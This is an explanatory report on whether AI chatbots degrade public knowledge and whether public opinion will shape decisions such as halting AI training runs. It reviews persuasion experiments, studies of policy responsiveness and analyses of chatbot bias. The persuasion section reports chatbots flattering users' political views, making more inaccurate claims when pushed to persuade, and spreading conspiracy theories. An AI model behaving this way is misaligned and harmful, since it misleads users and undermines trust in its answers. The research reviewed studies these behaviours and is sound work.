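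AI policy may be another exception, for reasons Simon and Altay themselves give. They think AI content could have more influence on subjects on which little other information circulates, and they attribute much of voters' resistance to persuasion to party loyalties formed early in life. Many voters have no settled opinion on whether to halt a training run and no party line to follow. Voters also learn readily when trusted journalists and scientists agree, as they did when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but AI experts disagree about the danger. The finding that adverts rarely change presidential votes is therefore weaker evidence that opinion on AI is hard to change.

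### From the crowd back to the experts

Chatbots largely avoid the problem of getting people's attention, because users come to them with questions. The UK AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32 per cent of chatbot users, or 13 per cent of eligible voters, had used chatbots for political information. The quality of chatbots' answers therefore matters more than the quality of a fake video that hardly anyone sees.

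Dan Williams thinks AI's answers are good enough to improve public knowledge. His March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, begins with social media, which he thinks shifted influence from experts and editors to the public. He argues that its main effect was to expose people to popular views that the established media had kept out, and to help people who held those views organise, rather than to trick people with false stories. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes his examples of these views, which include xenophobia, conspiracy theories and "quack science".

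Williams calls chatbots a "technocratising" force because they move influence back towards experts. He attributes this to the incentives of AI companies, which want to sell expert-level intelligence to as many customers as possible, whereas social media companies profit from attention. Partisan or false answers would make an AI company's product less useful to customers, and could damage its reputation or lead to lawsuits.

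About a century ago, the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that the modern world was too large for anyone to understand from direct experience. He wanted "intelligence bureaus" to gather facts scientifically and explain them to citizens and officials. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, Williams believes commercial chatbots now do something similar, although he concedes that experts make mistakes and that people's views may become less varied.

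Williams builds on an argument by the journalist Dylan Matthews, as Hvylya notes. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews divides communication technologies into those that make people's views of reality diverge and those that make them converge. The printing press made them diverge by spreading Protestant ideas and letting scholars compare contradictory texts. American network television had the opposite effect, since in the mid-1960s 90 per cent of the televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of three newscasts.

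Matthews expects chatbots to resemble television in this respect, because a chatbot gives roughly the same answer to everyone who asks a short question without much context. His main example is Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, users of Musk's social network asked Grok whether she had tried to run the agent over. Grok said she had not, which angered many conservatives in the discussion. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave similar answers, and Matthews thinks this is because the companies train their models on much the same data.

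This is a good example of a chatbot contradicting its owner's political allies, but the question was about what a video showed. Agreement between chatbots is less reassuring on questions that video can't settle, because models trained on the same text may share the same mistakes.

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence that chatbots help people learn about politics, in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. Their finding counts against the fear that chatbots leave voters misinformed. However, the chatbots only matched internet search, so the finding supports the claim that they do no harm more than the claim that they improve on what people had before.

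Whether chatbots improve public knowledge depends largely on what they replace. Imagine that a chatbot answers 85 per cent of political questions correctly, a good newspaper 95 per cent and a social media feed 60 per cent. People who switch from the feed gain 25 correct answers per hundred questions, while those who switch from the newspaper lose 10. With these figures, the public becomes better informed if more than about 29 per cent of the questions would otherwise have gone to the feed and the rest to the newspaper. Simon and Altay similarly say that chatbots could do harm less through their errors than by taking time away from better sources.

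Williams rejects the first claim in the chain, as do Simon and Altay, but their arguments are hard to reconcile. If people resist new information, they will resist accurate answers as well as false ones, and Simon and Altay consider AI's benefits for democracy still very speculative. The two arguments could both hold if people resist messages they did not ask for but listen to answers they requested, or if true claims are easier to defend. Simon and Altay mention a trial in which a chatbot reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in real conspiracies.

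### The *Financial Times* analysis

The data journalist John Burn-Murdoch tried to measure the effect that Williams describes. His article, published in the *Financial Times* on 28 March 2026, used data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). Hvylya reports that he compared the leading chatbots with tens of thousands of survey responses about policy and society, and found that every chatbot nudged users towards more moderate views. Grok pulled them towards the centre-right, while ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left by a similar amount.

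No human users took part in these conversations. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist who criticised the article in UnHerd (2026), describes the method as follows:

1. Burn-Murdoch used AI models to play the part of users. He gave half of them political beliefs taken from the survey and gave the other half none.
2. The simulated users discussed a range of political subjects with each chatbot.
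3. He then combined each user's original opinion with the chatbot's response, giving the opinion a weight of 80 per cent and the response 20 per cent.

The last step matters a lot, as an example shows. Suppose political views run from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right), and a chatbot gives everyone an answer at −2.

| User's view before | Chatbot's answer | User's view after |
|---|---|---|
| −9 | −2 | −7.6 |
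| 0 | −2 | −0.4 |
| 8 | −2 | 6.0 |

The distance between the two most extreme users falls from 17 points to 13.6, a reduction of 20 per cent. That figure comes from the chosen weight, not from observing how people respond. With a weight of 2 per cent, the distance would fall by 2 per cent. The method can still test whether chatbots give moderate answers even to users with strong views. If the chatbot told the users at −9 and 8 that each was right, their views would not move closer together.

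Burn-Murdoch justified the weight by citing a large study of chatbot persuasion. Rosen-Birch objects that the researchers had told the chatbots to persuade people, so the results do not measure how much an ordinary conversation changes someone's views. He also doubts that AI models playing users respond as humans do.

*AI Pandering* describes another experiment with simulated users that seems to contradict this finding. AI models adopted political personas without stating their ideology and talked to chatbots about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved towards the users' original views in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different sides and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. Both experiments measured what chatbots say to users with strong views, but neither measured what real people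 believed afterwards.

Matthews partly anticipates this. He calls sycophancy his biggest doubt, but suspects that it affects a minority of users, those who have given the chatbot a lot of context. If he is right, people who ask isolated questions will get similar answers, while those who confide in a chatbot for months will get more of what they want to hear. In *AI Pandering*, however, the pandering to personas emerged quickly.

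### Who chooses the answers

Chatbots' answers match expert opinion only if the companies that train them want them to. FitzGerald, at Queensland University of Technology, and her colleagues asked earlier chatbots about conspiracy theories and found large differences between them. Grok's "Fun Mode" performed worst. It rarely gave serious answers, described conspiracy theories as "a more entertaining answer" and offered to make pictures of them. The companies' choices about tone and safeguards were enough to produce very different products.

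Williams expects competition to discourage such choices, but it could also encourage them. Northwestern University professors Brady and Finkel argue in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* that advertising could push AI companies to compete for users' time, as it did social media companies. OpenAI began showing adverts in the free version of ChatGPT in early 2026. Within six weeks, its advertising revenue was running at more than $100 million a year.

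OpenAI says that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel reply that the business model can have an effect even if no advertiser changes an answer. A company that earns more from longer conversations has a reason to prefer a chatbot that flatters its users. That incentive would weaken Williams's argument most for people who use chatbots for free, while businesses that pay for accurate work would still have good reason to demand it.

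Roper is more concerned about ownership. He argues that a few AI companies are replacing the owners of newspapers and broadcasters as gatekeepers, and that they have less interest in challenging the powerful. He also points out that Google has tested rewriting publishers' headlines, so these companies can alter the evidence people see as well as summarise it.

Even if the owners are honest, the narrowing of ideas that worries Yang and colleagues could spread one source's errors to everyone. American network television gave viewers a shared picture of events, but Matthews describes the consensus behind it as limited and slanted. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in support of the Freedom Riders, who were protesting against segregation in the South. Viewers of all three networks might have agreed about civil rights partly because none of the networks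 let its reporters say more. Polarised media would have misled some viewers but let others hear the protesters' case.

Williams's argument is strongest on subjects such as vaccines, where experts broadly agree and a chatbot can pass on what they know. Experts have no such consensus on whether to halt a training run. A chatbot could still help voters, especially those who had heard only one side, by explaining fairly why Hendrycks wants a pause and why Amodei does not want a full stop. But some of the most widely used chatbots belong to the companies that would have to obey an order to halt. Researchers could check for bias by asking rival companies' chatbots the same questions about proposed AI laws and comparing the answers with surveys of independent experts. If each chatbot favoured its maker's position, the competition that Williams relies on would have failed on the subject that matters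 most here.

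## The case that public knowledge will matter little to these decisions

Some critics accept that AI may damage public knowledge but deny that this will impair the largest decisions about advanced AI. They argue that a few people will make those decisions whatever the public believes. A separate argument is that the public may be safer if it distrusts AI companies.

### A few people, often in secret

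OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves to delay training in 2026. The US government's decisions have also involved few people. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

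In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a handful of executives and officials are making decisions about advanced AI in backroom meetings, although 63 per cent of Americans favour a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, and Austin replies that nobody elected him to make that choice.

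Secrecy could exclude the public from these decisions. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that, by default, only a few teams, the leaders and the security staff at a company that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) would know about it for some months. The essay defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. It guesses that 3 to 9 months typically pass between a new capability and its announcement. If a company finds a danger in the first month and decides in the second whether to continue, the public will have no opinion, accurate or not, about that system.

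A few people could also make choices that last. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the governing board of the first AGI project would, by default, have the final say over the principles the system follows. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. That figure assumes superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend, and it rests largely on gut estimates. But the argument that a few people will make these decisions doesn't require such extreme concentration of power, since 25 people could decide about one training run without controlling anything else.

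### How far public opinion moves policy

The best-known evidence that the public has little influence comes from a 2014 article by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took survey answers on 1,779 proposed US policy changes between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government made each change within four years.

Gilens and Page found that the preferences of middle-income people predicted policy when considered alone. When they added the preferences of people at the 90th income percentile and the positions of interest groups, the estimated effect of middle-income opinion fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while that of affluent opinion was 0.76. If ordinary citizens have almost no influence, their mistakes about AI can hardly affect policy.

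Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalysed the same data in *When do the Rich Win?* and reached a different conclusion. They found that majorities of the middle and the rich agreed on 89.6 per cent of the proposals. In the 185 cases where the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

Because the two groups agree so often, their influence is also hard to separate. Bashir (2015) created artificial data in which middle-income opinion had more than half the effect of affluent opinion. In over a fifth of trials, Gilens and Page's method still estimated the effect of middle-income opinion at essentially zero. Their original model also left more than 90 per cent of the variation in policy outcomes unexplained.

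When ordinary people and the affluent agree, ordinary people could get what they want without having any power. Enns found in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where it would if lawmakers followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that getting the policies one wants is not the same as influencing them. The distinction matters because AI is a new subject on which the two groups might disagree, and people who get their way only when the affluent agree would then have no protection.

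The newest reply concerns an earlier method that Gilens used to separate the groups, which was to keep only the proposals that one group supported by at least 10 points more than the other. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when someone combines them. Four invented proposals show how:

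| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 80% | 45% |
| C | 50% | 20% | 15% |
| D | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Across all four proposals, the chance of adoption rises with support among the rich. The average chance is 30 per cent whether 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the poor are in favour, so the poor appear to have no influence. But between A and B, both of which the rich like more than the poor do, an extra 30 points of support among the poor goes with a 15-point higher chance of adoption. The same 15-point difference appears between C and D.

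These figures fit equally well with a government that follows only the rich and with one that responds to the poor but is 30 points more likely to adopt the proposals that the rich like better, perhaps because organised interests back them. Enns concludes that Gilens's data cannot show which income group the government responds to, but finds that they do show it responds to the public as a whole, at least as strongly as to business groups.

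In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated...”?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) asked Enns whether this changes the political conclusion much, since proposals that the affluent prefer still pass more often. Gelman also finds it hard to imagine that influence does not rise a lot between the 90th percentile of income and the very top. Enns agrees about the very top but says these data cannot measure influence there. A family at the 90th percentile in 2022 had an income of about $155,000, which is what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. The heads of AI companies are far richer than that, so the research does not show how much more influence they have than everyone else.

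It also provides little evidence about secret decisions, because pollsters can only ask about proposals they have heard of. Foreign policy may respond less to public opinion than domestic policy does. Enns and Wlezien cite a 2005 study by Jacobs and Page that found business leaders had more influence than the general public on foreign policymakers. Overall, the evidence gives us less reason to expect public influence over a sudden choice about a training run than over a law, but it does not support the claim that public opinion is irrelevant to policy.

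### When the public is paying attention

Public influence also depends on salience, which is how much people notice and care about an issue. Culpepper (2010) studied the rules for corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan and found that business power falls as salience rises. One reason may be that politicians watch public opinion more closely on salient issues. Butler, Walgrave and colleagues found that politicians judge public opinion more accurately when they think an issue matters to voters.

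Culpepper and Taeku Lee give an example in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, an interview with Grossmann (2026). In 2010, Senate Republicans were blocking the Dodd-Frank financial regulation bill. Senator Carl Levin obtained emails in which Goldman Sachs employees disparaged an investment the bank was selling to clients, and he confronted the bank's finance chief with the emails at a hearing. Republican opposition collapsed within days. The Republicans still disliked the bill, but they did not want to defend Goldman Sachs on television.

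The effect did not fully last. In 2018 the government exempted more banks from some of the rules. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, got into serious trouble in 2023. Culpepper expects companies to gradually weaken most such reforms once the public loses interest.

*Democracy's Denominator* examined hundreds of issues on the US policy agenda between 1947 and 2000 and found that policy tended to go against public opinion on the most salient ones. Issues may become salient because the government defies the public on them. The result may also depend on how the issues were chosen, since studies that start from the government's agenda give different results from studies that start from survey questions.

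Many decisions about AI get little public attention, even though AI itself is now a salient subject. *Quiet politics in tumultuous times* concludes that companies still lobby successfully on matters that few people follow. Voters may have strong opinions about superintelligence and never hear about the clause that defines which models a company must submit for testing.

### The floor and the ceiling

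Forethought distinguishes between raising the epistemic floor, which means improving everyone's epistemics, and raising the ceiling, which means improving the very clearest thinking. It leaves open which of these good outcomes require. The answer probably differs from one AI decision to another:

- **Halting a training run or shutting down a running system** depends mainly on the ceiling. A few testers, engineers and officials have to interpret technical evidence quickly.
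- **Passing a law on releases, or a ban on superintelligence,** depends on both. Legislators need good technical advice, but they also need to know that voting for the law won't cost them their seats.
- **Agreeing limits with China** depends on the ceiling during negotiations and on the floor afterwards, when the agreement has to survive changes of government.
- **Granting AI systems rights or dividing up resources** depends more on the floor. These are largely questions about values, and technical expertise cannot answer them.

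The argument that only a few people will make these decisions is therefore strongest for emergencies. Even then, officials can order a shutdown only if they have the legal power, which a legislature may have to grant years earlier. The House bill on emergency shutdowns would make such decisions less dependent on public opinion, but politicians who answer to voters would have to pass it.

### Distrust as a brake

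Where public opinion does matter, a poorly informed public might still push for good decisions if it is suspicious of the right companies. People who doubt an AI company's assurances may demand tests before it releases a model, where more trusting people might let it take risks. The public would probably vote to end the development of ever more powerful AI if it could, according to Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*.

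Trust can be dangerous. Rusbridger, in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, recalls that British MPs, regulators and even bank boards did not understand the derivatives that would cause the 2008 financial crash. Almost all the expertise was inside the firms that were losing control. More public confidence in those firms would not have made them safer.

But distrust helps people tell a dangerous AI system from a safe one only if they still trust someone who can tell the difference. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and an independent tester flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. A voter who distrusts the company but trusts the tester should put the chance that a model is dangerous at 47 per cent if the tester flags it and about 2 per cent if not. A voter who distrusts everyone will stay at 10 per cent either way.

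That second voter has to treat all models alike. If a 10 per cent chance of danger seems too high, they will want to stop every model, including the 90 safe ones in every hundred. If it seems acceptable, they will want to stop none, even after an accurate alarm. The first voter would stop 17 models in every hundred, eight of them dangerous, and let two dangerous ones through. Someone who thinks that even one dangerous model could end civilisation might reasonably prefer to stop all 100. But indiscriminate distrust does not reliably lead people to do that, because it also makes them less likely to believe the warnings that would persuade them to stop any model.

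AI may encourage the less useful kind of distrust, in which people doubt a company's safety claims and a whistleblower's evidence equally. A reader commenting on Forethought's essay argues that the main harm from convincing fakes is that people correctly recognise how hard it is to tell what is true, and then stop trying.

The argument about distrust is also in tension with the argument that only a few people will make the decisions. Public distrust can restrain a company only if the public has some influence, and if it has influence, its mistakes can do damage too. A critic can consistently say that the public matters for laws but not for emergencies, but public knowledge would then still be important for the laws that determine what anyone can do in an emergency.

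### How public beliefs reach the deciders

Bad information might still affect decisions made by only a few people, because leaders draw on many of the same sources as everyone else. Forethought describes a future in which powerful companies and governments mislead the public, but their own AI systems learn from the same misleading information, so the companies and governments also misunderstand what is happening. It also describes a future in which elites keep good information for themselves and deliberately leave everyone else confused, and does not know which is more likely.

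Companies can also influence officials' beliefs directly. In *Beyond formal politics*, Heinrich calls this "epistemic business power", the use of strategic communication to shape what policymakers, experts, journalists and the public believe and which issues they consider. It works best on officials who cannot check what they hear. When Rusbridger asked ChatGPT how many of Britain's 650 MPs had the expertise to question AI companies, it named one. A chatbot's guess is poor evidence, but if it is roughly right, most MPs depend on advisers they cannot easily judge. One misleading source can therefore do more damage when fewer people make the decisions.

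Voters also choose some of the people who will make these decisions. A president may decide about a training run in an afternoon, but the choice will depend on who was elected and which advisers they appointed. Most of the risk that nonplus describes involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent, because the company would have to get past a government with the means to stop it. Elections give voters only loose control over these decisions, though, because people choose a president for many reasons and may do so years beforehand.

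Public support matters more for an international agreement, which has to last. A US treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and a later president may try to withdraw. Presidents can make other kinds of agreement without the Senate, but a successor can abandon these more easily. If one party's voters come to believe that China is cheating or that the danger was invented, the agreement may not survive the next election, even if the people who negotiated it understood the science well.

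Public pressure can also help leaders who want to show restraint but fear losing to competitors. Such pressure can work quickly, as it did with Dodd-Frank. But a poll majority exerts little pressure unless people organise. Farrell and Han (2025) argue in *AI and Democratic Publics* that people take part in politics as members of groups, which develop a shared understanding of a problem by working on it together.

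One of their examples is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donor families joined it and helped shape a compromise that most of those involved could accept. This is good evidence that people without technical training can influence a technical decision. But the process took a decade, and a government would have far less time to decide about a training run.

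If groups like these matter more than average opinion, then it is important how well unions, churches, professional bodies and campaigns understand AI, and the floor and the ceiling leave this out. A country could have a poorly informed public and still make good AI policy if the groups that pressure politicians were well informed.

The belief that only a few people will make these decisions could also help make it true. O'Sullivan (2025) says in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology leaders promote the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep people safe from it. Enns warns that headlines claiming the rich always win may discourage people from taking part in politics. People who think they have no influence have little reason to learn about AI or to organise.

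### What would favour this view

If the few-deciders view is right, public knowledge could get worse without decisions about AI getting worse. The clearest support would be a measurable decline in what voters know about AI while officials' private assessments stayed accurate and their decisions sound. If public knowledge did not decline, sound decisions would be equally consistent with the view that AI does little harm to it.

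Comparing countries would also help test this view. If the quality of AI policy depended on officials' expertise and had little to do with how well informed voters were, that would suggest expert knowledge matters more than public knowledge. Company and government records could show whether leaders had settled the important choices before the public heard about them. Evidence against the view would include officials repeating popular falsehoods in private briefings, or abandoning a policy they thought correct because misinformed voters opposed it.

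The argument for distrust as a brake on AI needs a different study. Researchers could ask the people who trust AI companies least whether they believe independent safety tests, then show them the results of one test that found a danger and another that did not. If their support for a halt rose after the first result and fell after the second, their distrust would be helping them to judge. If their support stayed the same, their distrust might still slow AI down, but it would slow safe and dangerous systems alike.

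## Does AI change what people believe and divide them further?

Researchers can test part of the first claim in the chain, that today's AI damages public knowledge and trust. They ask some people to talk to an AI system, give others a different task, and compare the two groups' opinions afterwards. The results, from well over 100,000 conversations, leave little doubt that AI can change opinions. They are weaker evidence of whether the new opinions are less accurate, or of how often people have such conversations when they aren't paid to.

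### How far a conversation moves people

AI's first effects on people's opinions were small. Messages written by GPT-3, a model from 2020, raised Americans' support for a smoking ban or stricter gun control by about 2 to 4 per cent, according to *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024).

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Adults in Britain held more than 91,000 conversations with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. On average, participants moved about 9 points more than a control group that had no such conversation.

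The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive:

- **Conversation.** Talking to GPT-4o moved people 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message it had written.
- **Personal information.** Giving the model details about the participant added only about 0.4 points.
- **Size.** Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
- **Later training.** Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points, because OpenAI had trained the newer one differently after its initial training.
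- **Facts.** Models that had instructions to argue with facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found little benefit from tailoring messages, but it found no clear benefit from conversation either. The British experiments are better evidence on conversation because they were much larger.

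The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would change a participant's mind most, and sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. A group could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without any AI company's permission or safeguards.

Votes for president are harder to change. Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The conversations moved people by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). The effect was larger than that of a typical political advert, but smaller than the shift of 10 points or more when the subject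 was a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

Voters' views on halting a training run are largely unsettled, so the ballot measure is probably the better guide to how much AI could change them.

### More facts, fewer of them true

An AI system that changes people's minds could still leave them better informed if its claims were true. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked 466,769 claims made by the AI models in their study and rated 81 per cent as accurate. But the methods that made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to argue using facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

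The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. This combination made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate, in the experiments. A participant would therefore be given about 6.6 false claims instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 true ones instead of 4.7.

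The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both the British and the American experiments, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. More likely, a model makes false claims because it is pushed to supply many facts and runs short of good ones.

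An honest campaign could therefore make its chatbot more accurate without losing much persuasive power. But it would gain little, because listeners rarely notice. In experiments from 2026, participants were about as likely to think their partner had made things up when many of the claims were false as when few were. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

In the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting their opponents, although all were told to stick to facts.

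### Newer models against expert humans

The 2026 experiments just mentioned come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders who were offered cash prizes of up to £1,000. In total, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The table shows how much the conversations changed opinions about British policies, compared with a non-political chat.

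| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, but the AI still had an advantage. That advantage disappeared when the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as a debater, which reduced the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12.

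Most of the change in opinion faded. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment also doesn't show how AI compares with a friend, a doctor or a union representative, because all the persuaders were strangers.

Another team's results suggest that models became more persuasive during 2025. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested two Claude models on 10,417 people and found them no more persuasive than campaign videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven later models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. The chatbots raised support for letting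 illegal immigrants qualify for cheaper college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advert. The team measured this immediately after the conversation, so we don't know how long the advantage lasted. Instructions to use facts made the GPT models less persuasive, which casts some doubt on the importance of facts to persuasion.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

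The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Arguing with facts was among the best ways to change people's minds but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign a petition. Most of the additional signatures came from people who already supported the cause. AI might therefore affect politics mainly by mobilising supporters, which researchers would miss if they measured only opinions. But signing a petition is easy, and the experiments do not show that AI could get people to do something more demanding.

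### Correcting false beliefs

The same ability can correct mistakes. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI model then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. This surprised many researchers, who had thought evidence could not change such beliefs because they met psychological needs.

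Several later studies extended the result. Boissin and colleagues found that the conversations worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to theories about events still in progress. Officials would face such theories in an AI emergency, because rumours about an escaped model would spread before anyone had finished investigating.

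*Just the Facts* (2026) raises a doubt about the original measurements, because participants rated a summary of their belief that often included their own evidence. Someone who believed the moon landings were faked because the flag appeared to wave could learn why it moved, give the summary a lower rating, and still believe the landings were faked. The newer experiments therefore vary the wording of the summary and when participants rate it.

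*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that AI can also spread conspiracy theories. So these experiments do not show that AI makes beliefs more or less accurate overall. The outcome depends on what the people who build and instruct the models want, and on whether people who believe conspiracy theories choose to discuss them with a chatbot that will disagree.

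### From a paid study to a whole population

Effects are probably much larger in paid studies than in everyday life, because researchers pay participants to read and reply, and nobody argues the other side. People who join survey panels may also be easier to persuade. Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that their panel members engaged more with a chatbot than people who came to it through adverts on Meta's platforms. They also asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video advert's effect in a survey would remain on YouTube. The median guess was 14 per cent, with a range of 1 to 60 per cent.

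For a whole population, the change in opinion is roughly a product of four numbers:

*share of people reached × share of those who engage × effect on each × share of the effect that lasts*

Chen, Kalla and colleagues used Meta adverts to measure how many people would talk to a chatbot about politics if offered $1. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (just under 0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages. In their survey experiment, support for the immigration policy rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later.

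Suppose half of American adults, about 130 million people, saw the same advert. About 1.15 million would have a conversation, and if 5 per cent of them changed their minds for at least five weeks, the campaign would gain about 57,000 supporters, or 0.02 per cent of all adults. The table compares this with three other cases.

| Case | Adults who have the conversation | Effect on them after five weeks | Change among all adults |
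|---|---|---|---|
| Advert seen by half of adults | 0.44% | 5 points | 0.02 points |
| Same advert, more persuasive model | 0.44% | 7.8 points | 0.03 points |
| Slanted answers in the chatbots people already use | 13% | 5 points | 0.65 points |
| Same slant, with 14% of the effect | 13% | 0.7 points | 0.09 points |

The second case uses the 20-point effect of the later models and assumes it fades at the same rate. The third and fourth use the share of British voters who consulted chatbots about politics around the 2024 election, and assume every chatbot is slanted the same way. The last case uses the experts' guess about video adverts, which may not apply to conversations.

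Making the model 50% more persuasive hardly changes the result, but reaching 30 times as many people could decide a close vote. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same point about digital content generally. A popular item may reach hundreds of times as many people as a typical one, but the best message is rarely hundreds of times as persuasive. These figures support Simon and Altay's doubts about campaigns that must find an audience, but do not rule out large effects from a company that already has one.

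Cost is another obstacle for campaigns. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that winning a vote would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with adverts. But they assumed that chatbots keep all of their survey effect in real life and that adverts keep only 1 per cent, the lowest of the experts' guesses. With the median guess of 14 per cent, winning a vote with adverts would cost about $7.

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, worry that because most chatbot users today use one of a few models, a change to one model could move many people's beliefs in the same direction. They offer no experiment measuring how large this shift would be. It might be smaller if people notice the slant, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot is less persuasive when people think it is politically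 biased. That study used ChatGPT to try to correct mistaken beliefs about economics, so a reputation for bias can also stop people from accepting accurate answers.

The arithmetic above counts only one conversation per person, although many people talk to chatbots every day. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 12 points, 40 per cent of any effect remains a month later, and the effects simply add up. Someone who had one such conversation a month would eventually be 20 points from their original opinion just after each conversation and 8 points from it just before the next. But nobody knows whether the effects add up. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated exposure to partisan news and concluded that an experiment able to detect a cumulative effect would need an unrealistic number of participants. The experiments are therefore least informative about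 the slow accumulation of small harms that Kasirzadeh describes.

### Feeds and political division

AI also chooses which posts people see on social media. It does not have to attract an audience, because users open their feeds anyway. If it promotes hostile posts, it could increase affective polarisation even if it generates no content itself.

American polarisation was already high before generative AI arrived. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro measured how much more warmly Americans felt towards their own party than the other, on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap was about 27 points in 1978 and about 56 in 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release. Ranked feeds may have contributed to the later part of the increase but cannot explain the part before social media. Polarisation also fell over the same decades in some countries where people use the internet just as much, including Germany and Sweden.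 Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, nevertheless include social media among the causes of division, for much the same reason as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen.

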